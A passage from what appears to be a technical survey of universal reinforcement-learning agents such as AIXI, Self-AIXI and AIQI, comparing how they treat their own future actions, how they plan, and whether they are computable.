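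The difference matters when the environment contains similar agents. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats its action as an intervention always defects, because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other copy does. An agent that instead predicts with probability p that its copy will make the same choice expects a reward of 2p from cooperating and 3 − 2p from defecting, so it cooperates if p is greater than 0.75.

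In the earlier example with the controller's records, treating actions as evidence led the agent to overvalue L, because the controller knew something the agent didn't. The embedded agent forms beliefs about its own behaviour. If its candidates include the true universe, which a reflective oracle can again ensure, its predictions converge to the truth along the history it produces. But a planner can no longer assume that a merged predictor's probabilities are for actions treated as interventions, so the designer has to choose the predictor and the decision theory together.

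Planning remains after the merger. The embedded agent combines its predictions with either optimal planning or policy distillation, in which a policy learns to imitate the results of planning.

### What has become of planning

The agents differ mainly in how they account for actions they have yet to take.

| Agent | Basis for valuing later actions | Maximum taken in each cycle |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The best action after every possible percept | Over every action up to the horizon |
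| AIXItl | A provable lower bound on a program's value | Over programs |
| Compress and Control | Returns that followed similar states | Over the next action |
| Self-AIXI | Predictions of its own behaviour | Over the next action |
| AIQI | Returns that followed similar histories | Over the next action |

All four agents retain some form of planning. In AIXItl, it may take place inside the selected program. The other three reduce it to a single maximization per cycle and rely on repeated changes to the policy over the agent's life for the rest. This requires less computation per decision but more experience. For example, an agent that knew the rules of chess could calculate a winning sequence before its first game, while AIQI would have to find it by playing.

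Treating planning as prediction also makes the predictor more specific to the task. In AIQI, ψ predicts returns that depend on the horizon, discount factor and reward function, so changing any of these means learning new returns. With Self-AIXI, a designer could keep the environment model and recalculate the values for new rewards, although ζ would still predict the old behaviour. MuZero's value-equivalent model is between the two, since it still simulates actions but learns only what MuZero's value estimates and search require.

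### Whether these agents are more computable

Removing the planner does not make a universal agent computable. Suwandi's diagonal construction works against policies as well as predictors. For any computable policy, a computable environment can give a reward of 1 only for whichever of two actions the policy seems less likely to take. The policy then falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 3/8 per cycle. So no computable agent, whether or not it plans, can have AIQI's guarantee in all computable environments for any ε below 3/8.

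Reflective oracles allow a weaker result. Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so Self-AIXI can be limit computable while its class of environments includes every computable one. But the policy class they use also contains the Bayes-optimal policies for mixtures over those environments, which plan in full. Self-AIXI is therefore no more computable than a full planner that uses the same oracle. This fits the earlier finding that AIXI's uncomputability comes mostly from prediction.

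AIXItl is computable because it competes only with programs of length at most l that run for at most t steps per cycle. An environment that ran AIXItl to defeat it would need about t·2<sup>l</sup> steps per cycle. Compress and Control and AIQI-CTW use restricted density models, which makes them computable and fast enough to run. AIQI's theorem applies to AIQI-CTW only if the context trees can represent the returns of the agent's own policy, which changes as the trees learn. Nobody has shown that the trees can represent these returns.
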